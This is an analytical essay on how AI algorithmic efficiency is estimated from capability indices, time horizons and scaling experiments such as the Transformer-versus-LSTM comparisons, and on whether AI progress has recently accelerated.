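Much of the evidence for γ is indirect. Only the Llama 3.1 models' horizons came from running METR's tasks, in a test less careful than METR's usual ones. The team inferred the other horizons from benchmark scores. The Llama 3.1 models had also all trained on the same text, so the smaller ones used their compute less efficiently. To correct for this, Whitfill and his coauthors replaced each model's compute with the least compute that could have reached the same loss. A single slope then explained 95% of the variation within groups, up from 91%.

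The two studies can be checked against each other because the Rosetta Stone paper found that one unit of capability multiplies the time horizon by e^3.69, or about 40. Multiplying the index slope for Llama 3.1 by 3.69 gives 0.44, very close to γ. The older Llama families would give 0.66 and 0.74. If compute grew 4.5× a year, those slopes would reduce the 3.5× estimate to between 1.2× and 1.5×. Its agreement with other estimates near 3× therefore depends a good deal on choosing Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5.

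The estimate also depends on the period chosen. In METR's updated figures, the horizon doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025 and every 131 days since 2023. With γ at 0.454 and compute growing 4.5× a year, the longer period gives an efficiency gain of 3.8× a year and the recent one about 16×. Longer reasoning at inference probably accounts for part of the increase.

A time horizon is also an extreme example of a measure that depends on new abilities. It doesn't change when a model does a ten-minute task with less compute. It lengthens only when a model succeeds half the time at tasks too long for earlier models, and all the efficiency in the split is that success converted through γ.

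### How a new ability becomes compute saved

The rise in an index over a year has three parts:

rise in index = k × (growth of T) + e + n

The first part comes from extra compute. The second, e, comes from methods that get more out of compute on tasks that earlier methods could also do. The last part, n, comes from tasks that earlier methods could not do. Subtracting the contribution of compute leaves e + n, and dividing by k gives the residual:

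residual = (e ÷ k) + (n ÷ k)

Only e ÷ k measures fixed-task efficiency. The term n ÷ k has the same unit, but it doesn't reflect any reduction in the compute needed for an old task.

In an invented example on the scale of the public index, the slope is 6.5 points per natural log unit of compute. Compute grows 4.5×, or 1.50 log units, which accounts for 9.8 points. The index rises 16 points, so 6.2 points are unexplained. Dividing these by the slope gives 0.96 log units, a residual of 2.6×.

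Now suppose that 4 of the 6.2 points come from tasks that earlier methods could not do. The remaining 2.2 points are worth 0.34 log points, so efficiency on fixed tasks rose only by a factor of 1.4. The new abilities account for the other factor of about 1.9. If last year's best model took 100 units of compute, a developer relying on the residual would expect to match it now with 38 units, but would actually need 71.

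The residual is sensitive to the slope. With the same 16-point rise, a slope of 8 gives a residual of 1.6× and a slope of 5 gives 5.5×. A lower slope also increases the bias, because n is divided by the slope.

An assumed slope can be checked against cases where the index rose slowly. Epoch AI estimates that the index has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, but only 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length. With a slope of 6.5 and compute growing 4.5× a year, compute alone would have added 9.8 points a year to the second group. Unless those models' methods were getting worse, either their compute grew more slowly or the slope is lower than 6.5.

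The split between e and n is harder to check because the index uses average scores. A rise from 30% to 50% on a benchmark could come from questions that earlier models sometimes got right or from questions that none of them did. With results for individual questions, an analyst could measure the gain on questions that no earlier model had answered correctly. That gain would be an upper limit on n for the benchmark, since earlier methods might have solved some of those questions with more compute.

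The rates in the table don't show whether the bias is large or small. The direct comparison at similar index values should give a lower rate than the 6×, because it should leave out most new abilities. Its median is higher instead, but its results are too scattered for a reliable comparison.

### When there is no amount of compute to save

The equation for the index can always be solved for T, so it implies that old methods could reach any score with enough compute. Suppose instead that last year's best model scored 130 and that its methods level off at 140. One curve with this shape, and with a slope of 6.5 points at last year's compute T₀, is:

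index = 140 − 10 × (T ÷ T₀)^(−0.65)

The table shows how much compute last year's methods would need under each assumption.

| Index to reach | If the line continues | If the methods level off at 140 |
|---|---|---|
| 135 | 2.2× | 2.9× |
| 139 | 4.0× | 35× |
| 139.9 | 4.6× | 1,200× |
| 146 | 12× | No amount is enough |

The new model in the example scores 146. If the old methods follow the straight line, they would need 12× as much compute to reach that score, and dividing by the 4.5× growth in compute gives an efficiency gain of 2.6×. If they follow the other curve, they never reach 146, however much compute they use. In that case, 2.6× is too high as a measure of efficiency on fixed tasks, and it can't measure how much compute the old methods would have needed, because no amount would have been enough. Estimates are also unreliable for scores just below the curve's limit, where a small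 change in the target score greatly changes the compute required.

Some limits of this kind are obvious. A text-only model can't describe a photograph, however much text it is trained on. Other limits are hard to establish, because nobody trains an outdated design with 1,000 times its usual compute to see whether its performance levels off. In those cases, an analyst can report how far the target is above the best result from the old methods, and treat any conversion of that gap into compute as an extrapolation.

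### The gain from reasoning models

Researchers also use this conversion for single techniques. In a 2023 paper on improving models after training, Tom Davidson and his coauthors defined a technique's compute-equivalent gain as the factor by which training compute would have to grow to improve performance by the same amount. They studied methods such as better prompts, tool use and choosing the best of several answers. Most had a gain of more than 5×, and some more than 20×.

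Compute-equivalent gain puts very different techniques in one unit, which is useful to someone deciding where to spend money. A technique can have such a gain even if more training compute couldn't have produced the same ability. For example, a model with a web browser can look up this morning's news, which a model without one can't know at any scale. The browser has a meaningful compute-equivalent gain on a test of general knowledge, where larger models do remember more, but not on a test about today's news, where no amount of training compute would match it.

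Reasoning models are the most important recent case. In 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimated their gain at about 10× on some benchmarks. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* summarizes this result as an improvement as big as the Transformer, also only on some benchmarks. A 10× gain is 2.30 log points. Spread over two years, it is 3.2× a year, which would be enough to account for an entire residual of about 3× a year.

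That makes it important to decide what kind of gain the 10× was. Some of it came from inference compute, which reasoning models use heavily. Some was ordinary efficiency, on problems that a larger model without long reasoning would also have solved. Some came from problems that needed many dependent steps, which earlier models may have failed at any feasible size. The 10× figure doesn't separate these, and its dependence on the benchmark is a reason not to apply it to everything a model does. The gain also came from a single change in method, so a trend fitted across it will overstate future gains unless gains of similar size keep occurring.

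### Two boundaries between efficiency and capability

Even with perfect data, researchers would disagree about which gains count as efficiency. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli of the research organization GovAI contrasts his own boundary between efficiency and capability with one that Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson drew in 2025. Eth and Davidson count it as a capability gain when a system can do new tasks or gets better at tasks it could already attempt. They define efficiency as reaching a given level of capability with less compute.

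Tadepalli models AI systems that do AI research. He defines capability as the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency as useful output per unit of inference compute on the tasks it already does. If a model writes better code with the same compute, he counts the improvement as efficiency.

| What improves | Residual from an index | Eth and Davidson | Tadepalli |
|---|---|---|---|
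| The same quality of code for less compute | Efficiency | Efficiency | Efficiency |
| Better code for the same compute, on a task AI already does | Efficiency | Capability | Efficiency |
| A task that no earlier system could do | Efficiency | Capability | Capability |

Eth and Davidson's boundary between efficiency and capability is closer to ordinary usage, but the same discovery can fall on either side of it. A better training method counts as an efficiency gain if a developer uses it to match last year's model with a third of the compute, but as a capability gain if the developer uses it to build a better model with the same compute as last year's.

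Tadepalli avoids this by asking which task improved, but he has to assume that quality and quantity are interchangeable within a task, so that one outstanding piece of work equals many adequate ones. He is uneasy about that assumption for research as a whole. Standard models imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, and he finds that implausible. He thinks the assumption is easier to accept for a single task, though he admits that the same criticism applies. It would be hard to accept for choosing research directions, where a thousand mediocre proposals may be worth less than one good one. In his model, AI that became better than the best humans at choosing research directions would still count only as more efficient.

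His boundary also depends on a rule for when AI can do a task, and he uses METR's 50% horizon. Under that rule, a model that goes from 40% to 60% reliability on some kind of task has gained a capability, and one that goes from 60% to 95% has become more efficient. The second change would matter more to many employers.

### Which efficiency data Tadepalli uses

For his efficiency rate, Tadepalli doesn't use a residual from the capability index or from time horizons. He averages four estimates that try to hold the task and the level of performance fixed:

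| Estimate | Log points per year | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Inference prices at a fixed GPQA Diamond score, adjusted for hardware | 1.17 | 1/2 |
| Pretraining compute for language models, 2012–2023 | 0.99 | 1/6 |
| Pretraining innovations whose benefit doesn't depend on scale, 2012–2023 | 0.09 | 1/6 |
| Training compute for image classifiers | 0.92 | 1/6 |

The weighted average is 0.92 log points a year, or 2.5×. He uses a range of 0.42 to 2.02 log points, or 1.5× to 7.5×.

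He gives prices half the weight because they are the only one of the four estimates that concerns inference, and the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on inference compute. The price data come from a small group of open models over a short period, so he also gives weight to the other three estimates. Those cover about a decade, count operations directly and hold performance fixed by design, but they measure training.

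He sets aside Epoch AI's much larger price declines of 9× to 900× a year because they also reflect cheaper hardware, changes in pricing, and reductions in inference compute that developers achieved by using more training compute. He cites an estimate that reducing inference compute tenfold this way takes 10 to 100 times more training compute. Moving compute from inference to training isn't an overall gain in efficiency, so he is right not to use the raw figures. However, the adjusted rate of price decline he uses removes only the effect of cheaper hardware, and may still include some of this shift.

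The result depends most on the two extreme entries. Leaving out the 0.09 and rescaling the other weights raises the average to 1.08 log points, or 3.0× a year. The pretraining figure has little effect by comparison. It comes from the preprint by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, and using the shorter 6.1-month halving time from their published version would raise the average only to about 0.98.

The capability index plays a small part in his calculation. He needs the share of time-horizon growth that came from better methods, and he takes 46% from the split by Whitfill and colleagues. As a check, he notes that in the Rosetta Stone figures, methods account for 0.30 units a year and compute for 0.27, a methods share of 52%. He calls the check independent, but both estimates rely on Llama 3.1 for part of their slope.

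Fixed-task data fit his definition as long as advances that improve work on an old task also make the old standard more efficient to reach. The data miss improvements in quality above the chosen score, which he also counts as efficiency. So 2.5× could be too low by his definition, even though it avoids the bias of an index.

### When the whole residual is the right number

Someone who wants to know how much software contributed to AI progress has good reason to reject the split between e and n, because new abilities also come from better methods and are often their most valuable result. An estimate that left them out would credit the inventors of reasoning models for doing existing tasks with less compute, but not for making it possible for computers to solve new problems.

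For that purpose, the whole residual is the right measure, and it is clearer in index points. In the invented example, methods added 6.2 points, regardless of which tasks those points came from. The Rosetta Stone paper also reports its result in capability units, finding that better methods would still raise capability by about 0.3 units a year if training compute were held constant. Converting such a gain into compute does no harm in a forecast of the index itself, because multiplying by the same k later gives the original points back.

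Counting new abilities as efficiency gains is a problem when the compute multiple is used in another calculation, such as what it would cost a rival to reproduce last year's model or how many copies of an AI researcher a data center could run. A residual of 2.6× doesn't mean that the same chips can do 2.6 times as much of last year's work.

### When the bias runs the other way

An index can also miss progress on old tasks, in which case even the full residual may be smaller than the gain in fixed-task efficiency. Saturated benchmarks are one cause. The S-curve corrects for the slow gains near 100%, but many benchmarks have errors in their answer keys. If 6% of the answers in a key are wrong, a perfect model scores about 94%, and so does every later model. This ceiling appears in the fit as a limit on the models' capability. In the example, suppose the index should have risen 19 points, and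 the 3 points it missed were on old tasks. Fixed-task efficiency would then have risen 2.2× instead of 1.4×, and the full residual would be 4.1×.

Saturation can also push the estimate up. If the largest models in a family are close to the top of their benchmarks, they appear to gain less from their extra compute than they really do, and k comes out too low. Using a k of 5.5 instead of 6.5 in the example would turn a residual of 2.6× into 4.1×. An analyst can find out which effect is larger by removing benchmarks on which the best models score above, say, 90% and re-estimating both k and the trend.

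The index also depends on which abilities its benchmarks test. The Rosetta Stone paper suggests that its benchmarks lean toward mathematics and reasoning, and the index leaves out speed and price. If a developer's models improve mainly at things that few benchmarks test, the gains will hardly appear in the index. The paper found that Claude models did better than the index predicted on a set of real software problems and worse on an image test, while Google's Gemini models did unusually well on the image test.

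The differences are large enough to affect an efficiency estimate. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Barry and Lee, 2026) gives the model scores of 166 overall, 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering. At 6.5 points per log unit, the 6-point gap between the two subjects would correspond to a 2.5× difference in compute, almost as much as the example's residual for a year. Each subject would need its own slope, but an analyst who measures only mathematics could report a very different rate of progress from one who measures only software engineering in the same models.

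## Testing whether the gain is the same at every scale

If algorithmic efficiency tripled last year, a developer with 100 units of compute and a developer with a million units should both match their old results with a third of the compute. That follows from capability = f(A × T), because A is a single number that multiplies whatever compute a developer has. On a chart of loss against the logarithm of compute, better methods then move the curve left by the same distance at every height. Anyone who reports a single yearly rate assumes this parallel shift.

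Better methods could instead make the curve steeper. The old and new curves would then be close together for small training runs and far apart for large ones. The efficiency gain would be scale-dependent, meaning that the compute saved would depend on the size of the run.

### How the gain grows when the curve steepens

Suppose the old and new methods both follow power laws with the same irreducible loss E, but with different exponents:

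old methods: L − E = c₁ × T^(−u)

new methods: L − E = c₂ × T^(−v)

If a developer trains a new model with compute T, the old methods reach the same loss at a compute T_old that satisfies c₁ × T_old^(−u) = c₂ × T^(−v). Solving for T_old and dividing by T gives:

gain = T_old ÷ T = (c₁ ÷ c₂)^(1/u) × T^(v/u − 1)

When u and v are equal, the last factor is 1 and the gain is the same at every scale, but when v is larger than u, the gain grows as a power of compute. Even a small difference makes the gain grow noticeably, because loss falls so slowly with compute. With u = 0.065 and v = 0.090, every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by 10^0.38, or about 2.4.

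### Small Transformers against small LSTMs

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and others at MIT, tests whether the efficiency gain differs with scale. The team set out to account for the 22,000× gain that Ho and colleagues' time trend implies for language models.

They first trained small Transformers, changing one component at a time and measuring the compute needed to reach the same loss. Most changes reduced compute by less than a factor of two. The usual schedules for adjusting the learning rate differed by under 5%, and an older optimizer (the procedure that updates the model's parameters) needed 1.67 times as much compute as a modern one. Multiplying all the separate gains, including the gain from adopting the Transformer, predicts a combined gain of 21.7×, but making all the changes together gave only 7.9×. Multiplying published gains for individual techniques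 can therefore overstate their joint effect.

Three innovations were hard to test at this size, so the team took estimates from other research: no more than 3× for better data, 1.68× for better ways of splitting text into tokens, and 2× for mixture-of-experts, in which each token passes through only part of the network. Even with all three, the total is about 80×, which leaves a factor of roughly 275 unexplained.

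The team then compared three designs at a range of tiny sizes, between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters. One was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a kind of recurrent network that was standard for language modeling before the Transformer arrived in 2017. The others were a modern Transformer and a "retro" Transformer without four later improvements.

The modern and retro Transformers improved with compute at nearly the same rate, so the later improvements looked like a parallel shift. The LSTM improved more slowly than either. At a loss of 5.3, which a Transformer reaches with about 10¹⁵ FLOP, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer. At a loss of 4.4, which takes a Transformer about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, it needed 29 times as much. (The paper's first version, from 2025, had 6.3× and 26×.)

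The second scale-dependent change concerns how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training data. The team calculated its effect from published formulas, without training any models. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most additional compute into model size. The Chinchilla study of 2022 found that model size and data should grow together. If the Chinchilla law is correct, a developer who followed the older advice wasted little compute in small runs and a great deal in large ones. By the team's formula, switching to the newer advice gives an efficiency gain of about 1.2× at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.7× at 1.3 × 10²² and 7× at 10²³. These figures assume that developers followed each recommendation in turn, and the team acknowledges that for many models nobody knows whether they did.

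### From 10¹⁶ to 10²³ FLOP

To compare these results with the 22,000×, the team extended the fitted curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the typical compute of notable models in 2023. At that scale, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers gives a gain of 352×, the Chinchilla correction 3.7× and everything else about 2.6×. Together they multiply to 3,360×, or 2.1× a year over eleven years. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of that gain on a log scale. The remaining gap to 22,000× is a factor of 6.5, which could come from data, tokenization or many small improvements that the team didn't test.

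The first version of the paper gave a 2023 total of 6,930×. It also extrapolated to 2025, slightly beyond 10²³ FLOP, and got 21,400×. The revised version includes LSTMs almost twice as large as before, and the 2023 total fell by half.

A reader can see why the total is so unstable by extrapolating from the two measured points alone. In the revised figures, the gain grows by a factor of 3.67 while compute grows by a factor of 30, so the exponent is ln 3.67 ÷ ln 30 = 0.38. Going from 10¹⁵ to 10²³ FLOP multiplies compute by 10⁸ and the gain by about 1,150:

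7.9 × 1,150 ≈ 9,000

| Compute used by the Transformer | Gain over the LSTM, first version | Gain over the LSTM, revised version |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ FLOP (measured) | 6.3× | 7.9× |
| 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP (measured) | 26× | 29× |
| 1.3 × 10²² FLOP (extrapolated) | 5,900× | 4,100× |
| 10²³ FLOP (extrapolated) | 14,000× | 9,000× |

Both measured gains went up in the revision, but the extrapolated gain at 10²³ fell by a third. The lower point rose proportionally more, which made the line flatter. On a logarithmic scale, the distance from the lower measurement to 10²³ is 5.4 times the distance between the two measurements, so any proportional error in the ratio of the two gains is raised to the power of 5.4. Lowering or raising the 29× by 20% would change the 9,000× to roughly 2,700× or 24,000×.

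The team used all their best runs above 10¹⁶ FLOP, which is better than using two points, but the runs still end about five orders of magnitude short of 2023's models. Their sensitivity analysis gives a range of 485× to 35,860×, and a wider one of 17× to 2.16 million×. The experiments are good evidence that the gain from Transformers grows with scale, but they leave its size at the frontier very uncertain.

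Part of the extrapolation can be checked. At 2017 compute levels, the fitted curves give a gain from Transformers of about 77×, while Ho and colleagues attributed 60× to the same change. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) cites 10–50× at large scale. These figures roughly agree, but they test only the first few orders of magnitude of the extrapolation.

Josephson's team had reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They reviewed successive generations of well-documented models and sorted innovations by whether they helped small models or only large ones. On a model of 165 million parameters, three innovations that helped at every size gave a combined gain of about 3.5×. Josephson suggests that the innovations that helped only large models may account for about 99% of the cumulative gain. But he relied on the literature for much of the sorting and did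 not test each innovation at several scales. Gundlach's team points out that FlashAttention, one of the three, saves time and energy without reducing the number of operations. It therefore can't have contributed to a saving in FLOP.

### Old inventions that look like new ones

A residual can rise in a year when no algorithm has improved. Suppose all developers already use Transformers and quadruple their training compute, but an analyst still converts performance into compute with the curve for LSTMs. With the exponents above, LSTMs would need 4^1.38 = 6.8 times as much compute to match the new models as to match the old ones. Dividing by the actual fourfold increase in compute leaves a residual of 1.7×. The analyst would record a 70% rise in efficiency, although developers had only used an invention from 2017 in larger training runs.

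An analyst who used the slope for Transformers would get a residual of exactly 1. The MIT team makes the same comparison for a series of modern models whose training scale grows with the frontier. Their efficiency grows 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, which is 0.49 log points, or nearly half of Ho and colleagues' estimated trend. For the same models and dates, growth is 0% a year when the baseline is an ordinary Transformer.

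Epoch AI accepts in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that much of the measured gain might come from scaling up a handful of such changes. The risk is greatest in a regression like Ho and colleagues', which covers both recurrent networks and Transformers. Studies that take their compute slope from recent model families largely avoid it, as long as methods introduced since those models haven't made the curve steeper again.

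Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in an appendix. The usual residual comes from the model C = A × T, in which C is an index of capability. They replace it with:

C = min(A, T) × T

In this model, better methods raise capability only while there is enough compute to use them. Once A exceeds T, capability stays at T² until compute grows. The table shows the usual calculation, C ÷ T, for this model.

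| What has happened | A | T | C | Measured efficiency, C ÷ T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Methods become twice as good | 200 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Compute then doubles | 200 | 20 | 400 | 20 |

The residual doesn't rise when the methods improve, but doubles later, when the only change is a larger training run. Real innovations are unlikely to be this extreme, since Transformers beat LSTMs even in the smallest runs, but their timing error has the same cause.

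### Small developers and large ones

If the gain depends on scale, developers with different budgets have seen different rates of progress. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), from Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, calculates these rates from the first version of the paper. Between 2017 and 2025, a developer who kept up with the growth in compute gained 21,400× in efficiency, doubling about every 7 months, while one who stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP gained 155×, doubling about every 13 months. Nearly all of the 155× came from adopting the Transformer, so a developer who stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP has gained little since adopting it.

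Cunningham and colleagues list the rates from the same research as 2.5× a year at the frontier and 1.5× at small scale, while Forethought's doubling times imply about 3.3× and 1.9×. Spreading the same gains over eleven years instead of eight would give 2.5× and 1.6×, so the choice of period probably explains most of the difference. When a gain includes a single large step, its annual rate depends heavily on how many years with little progress are included in the average.

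In the regression by Mertens and colleagues, the shared gain also appeared bigger for larger models, but the estimate was too imprecise to confirm this. If the pattern is real, a small developer can't predict its own savings from a rate measured on frontier models. The MIT team expects new architectures of this kind to widen the gap between large and small developers.

### Compute saved at the old score, or needed for the new one

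Anson Ho (2024), in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress*, pointed out that people use "algorithmic progress" to mean either how much less compute 2024 methods need to match 2020 performance, or how much more compute 2020 methods would need to match 2024 performance. Ho noted that discussions often conflate the two, and that there was little reliable experimental evidence about how much they differ.

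The efficiency gain is the same at the old and new scores when the curve shifts in parallel. In the running example, new methods match last year's 100-unit model with 33 units, and old methods need 1,200 units to match this year's 400-unit model, so the gain is 3× at both scores. Suppose instead that the new curve is steeper, with the exponents measured for Transformers and LSTMs, and the gain at the old score is still 3×. This year's model uses 12 times as much compute as new methods need to reach the old score, so the gain at the new score is 3 × 12^0.38, or 7.7×. Old methods would then need about 3,100 units to match this year's model.

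The first quantity is fixed-task efficiency. A residual from an old scaling curve measures the second, because the analyst asks what the old methods would have needed to reach the new score. A steeper curve therefore makes the residual larger, even if the new model can do nothing that a big enough old model couldn't. This bias is separate from counting new abilities as efficiency, but the two are hard to tell apart in practice because in both cases the old methods never reached the new score.

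For the same reason, "the gain at 10²³ FLOP" depends on which model uses that much compute. If the Transformer uses 10²³ FLOP, the two-point extrapolation gives a gain of 9,000×, so an LSTM would need 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP to match it. If the LSTM uses 10²³ FLOP, a Transformer could match it with about 1.4 × 10²⁰, a gain of only 700×. Nobody has trained an LSTM with close to 10²³ FLOP, so both figures come from extrapolating a curve that may level off well below that scale.

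A steeper curve should make the fixed-score estimate smaller than the residual. Yet the fixed-score estimates for recent language models, at around 10× a year, are higher than most residuals. Some other factor must outweigh the effect of scale in those data, and distillation is an obvious candidate.

### How good was the LSTM?

The fairness of the comparison depends on how well the older design, the LSTM, was tuned. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but the MIT team found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. The team put the same effort into tuning the learning rate for both designs, but concedes that better settings could narrow the gap or even change the slopes.

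The recommended settings for LSTMs include dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to prevent it from memorizing a small dataset. The experimenters chose to remove it, which lowered the loss of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. With an irreducible loss of 1.9 and the LSTM exponent above, that is equivalent to using about eight times the compute, as large as the Transformer's entire measured advantage at the smallest scale. Another such improvement to the LSTM would reduce the gain at every size, and reduce it further at the frontier if it also made the LSTM's curve steeper.

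The LSTMs also had a single layer. This was a reasonable choice because one layer did better than two at both the smallest and the largest sizes the team compared. But developers restricted to LSTMs would be unlikely to keep that design while increasing compute a millionfold.

The gain from mixture-of-experts, by contrast, may depend on scale, though the team counts it as a constant 2×. Forethought cites two studies in which the gain grows with compute, one estimating 7× at 10²² FLOP and the other 20× at 10²⁰. A commenter on *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, the team's LessWrong forum post about the paper, argued that mixture-of-experts models need more training data per active parameter than ordinary models do, so comparisons that give both the same amount understate the gain. The commenter read a study that allowed for this as showing a gain of 3× when one eighth of the network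 is active and 6× when one thirty-second is. If these estimates are right, scale-dependent changes matter even more than the team claims. The 0% growth relative to ordinary Transformers would also be wrong, because that figure depends on the gain staying at 2×.

### Data and post-training

The experiments cover only pretraining on a fixed body of web text, so they don't measure gains from changes to the data or to post-training. The 88% is therefore a share of the gains Gundlach's team could reconstruct, not of all progress, and it doesn't contradict Millidge's view that most progress comes from data.

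The gain from data may also depend on scale, possibly in the other direction. Forethought cites a paper which found that filtering training text helps at small compute but helps less as compute grows, until unfiltered text works best. This would support the suspicion that the 12× data gain measured at up to 10¹⁹ FLOP is too high for a frontier model.

Reinforcement learning probably works better in larger models. A model has to solve some problems by chance before training can reinforce its successes, and Forethought cites reports that small models stop improving at a much lower level. But nobody has measured how the gain changes with compute. Forethought thinks post-training is rather likely to depend strongly on scale, but says there is no conclusive evidence. A test would also be harder to design than for pretraining, because reinforcement learning comes last, after many choices about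 data and earlier training that would have to be held constant.

### Did developers find these methods because they were scaling?

Cunningham and colleagues write that the MIT study shows "conclusively" that C = A × T is misspecified. That is too strong, because the study compares very small models and its result depends mostly on one change of architecture. Two innovations are also a small sample for predicting a third. In their appendix, Cunningham and colleagues raise a deeper question about what the history means, which would remain even if every number in the study were right.

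Developers may have found methods suited to large runs because they were planning large runs. They had little reason to look for designs that would help only at a scale they couldn't afford, and no way to validate them. If compute had stopped growing, researchers might have looked for methods that get more out of small runs, and found them. Economists call this directed technical change. If so, slow progress at 10¹⁸ FLOP partly reflects which methods researchers looked for, and an analyst can't assume that progress would be equally slow if compute stayed fixed. That assumption matters for forecasts of self-sustaining acceleration.

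Tom Davidson objects that researchers may not need large runs to find such methods, since they can extrapolate from smaller experiments. He also notes that progress hasn't slowed even though fewer developers now train at the frontier. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading lab now uses dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, which is enough to reveal many scale-dependent gains. Both could be right, and the compute available for experiments seems to matter as well as the size of the final run.

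A direct test would need capable researchers to spend years improving training at a fixed, small scale. The closest thing to that is the effort to match GPT-2 as cheaply as possible, which kept the same modest target. Byrnes guessed that better algorithms contributed a factor of 5 there, more than the MIT team measured between its retro and modern Transformers. This fits the idea that people find small-scale gains when they look for them. But his guess covers only one project, and he credited data, which the MIT experiments left out, with more of the saving than algorithms.

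## Judging a claim that efficiency gains have sped up

If an analyst counts the same amount of new ability as efficiency every year, the residual will be too high, but it will still show whether efficiency gains have sped up. A claim that they have therefore depends on the error staying constant, which is least likely when developers have just changed how they build models.

### Four ways for a score to rise faster

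The yearly rise in a capability index combines extra compute, better efficiency on old tasks (e) and tasks that older methods could not do (n). A comparison between two periods needs one more term, d, for any rise that comes from a change in the index and not in the models:

rise in index = k × (growth of T) + e + n + d

An increase in any of the four terms bends the chart upward, but only an increase in e means that efficiency gains on fixed tasks have sped up. Other observations can show which terms increased.

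| What increased | What later models should do | Observation that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute, by more than the analyst assumed | Return to the old pace when compute does | The bend disappears when the analyst plots scores against all training and inference compute instead of dates |
| New abilities, once | Keep the gain but improve at the old pace | The extra gain comes from questions no earlier model had answered, and the compute needed for old scores falls no faster than before |
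| Fixed-task efficiency | Keep improving at the new pace | The compute needed for several old scores falls faster than before |
| What the score measures | Depends on the index | The bend shrinks when the analyst rescores old and new models on one unchanged set of tasks |

A modest acceleration in the score can imply a very large one in the residual. Epoch AI's index has recently gained 14 points a year. At the slope of 6.5 points per log unit that Cunningham and colleagues use, compute growing 4.5× a year accounts for 9.8 of those points. The residual is the other 4.2 points, which is 0.65 log units, or 1.9× a year. If the index's growth doubled to 28 points a year while compute grew as before, the residual would more than quadruple to 18.2 points, which is 2.80 log units, or 16× a year.

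Compute growth would have to rise from 4.5× to about 39× a year to explain the same doubling on its own. No developer could sustain that for long. A single model can beat the trend with much less extra compute.

### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures: Epoch's own capability index, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2. WeirdML V2 is a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models solve by writing code.

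A flexible curve can always fit past data at least as well as a straight line, so Epoch AI compared curves by how well they predicted later data. It fitted eight curves, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date, to the data up to a cutoff date and measured each one's error on later models. Then it moved the cutoff forward by one observation and repeated the process. It had chosen in advance to use the error over the six months after the cutoff as its main measure. It also dropped observations to see whether the ranking depended on a few models, and prepared the data in four ways. One of these interpolates daily between record-setting models, because frequent releases can otherwise look like faster progress.

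Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. For those three, two straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning models started higher and improved roughly two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted well, so Epoch AI could not determine the growth rate. On WeirdML, the fourth measure, a single straight line predicted best.

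This is good evidence that the scores sped up, but it is weaker than three independent confirmations because all three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics. The paired lines also had an advantage in predicting later models' scores, because they require knowing whether each model is a reasoning model, while the other curves need only its date.

The test uses scores and dates but no compute figures, so it can't establish that efficiency sped up. The initial jump looks like a one-time new ability. The steeper slope is harder to explain, because within a few months developers used more inference compute, did more reinforcement learning and trained models to reason at length. Some of the slope probably comes from post-training compute that many datasets leave out, and that part should fade as growth in post-training slows.

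The WeirdML result is a reason to doubt that efficiency rose on all kinds of tasks. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. A general gain in efficiency should have raised these scores faster too. However, the WeirdML data include only about a year of models from before the change, so the test could easily have missed a bend in the trend.

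### The jump in Anthropic's scores

Anthropic keeps its own version of the capability index, probably with more tasks in which a model writes code and works through many steps. In the spring of 2026, its new model Claude Mythos Preview gained about six months' worth of progress on that index in two months. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, offers four explanations:

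- The score was a fluke, or Anthropic was catching up after lagging behind.
- Anthropic increased training compute by an unusually large amount, which it can't keep doing.
- The model learned general skills for long tasks, in which case the faster pace should continue.
- AI made Anthropic's researchers so productive that they now make progress three times as fast.

Todd finds the first two most plausible but doesn't rule out any of them.

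A larger training run could explain the whole jump. Mythos costs about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which Todd takes as a sign that it is about five times as large. A model that size needs five times the compute even if it trains on the same amount of text. On Epoch AI's index, four extra months of progress are worth about 4.7 points. At 6.5 points per log unit of compute, gaining those points requires only about twice as much compute as the trend would predict. This calculation shows that a larger run could have been enough to produce the jump, but not that it did. The numbers come from a different index, and the higher price may partly reflect a higher markup.

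Whether a model looks ahead of trend also depends on which models it is compared with. Mythos was far ahead of Anthropic's own trend, but close to where the best models from all companies were already heading. Outsiders estimated that it would score about 161 on Epoch AI's index, roughly on trend. A commenter on Todd's post pointed out that this estimate was a conversion of Anthropic's own scores. It seems to contradict Anthropic's chart mainly because the two charts include different sets of other models.

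Todd is most skeptical of the productivity explanation. The median estimate among Anthropic's researchers was that the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had doubled their productivity. For Mythos, the geometric mean of their estimates was a fourfold gain. Anthropic thought this would speed up overall progress less than twofold, since research also needs compute. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, put the true productivity gain nearer 1.6×, which Todd converts into progress about 1.2 times as fast. Neither estimate of the speedup in overall progress is close to threefold, and the people who built Mythos had mostly worked with weaker models.

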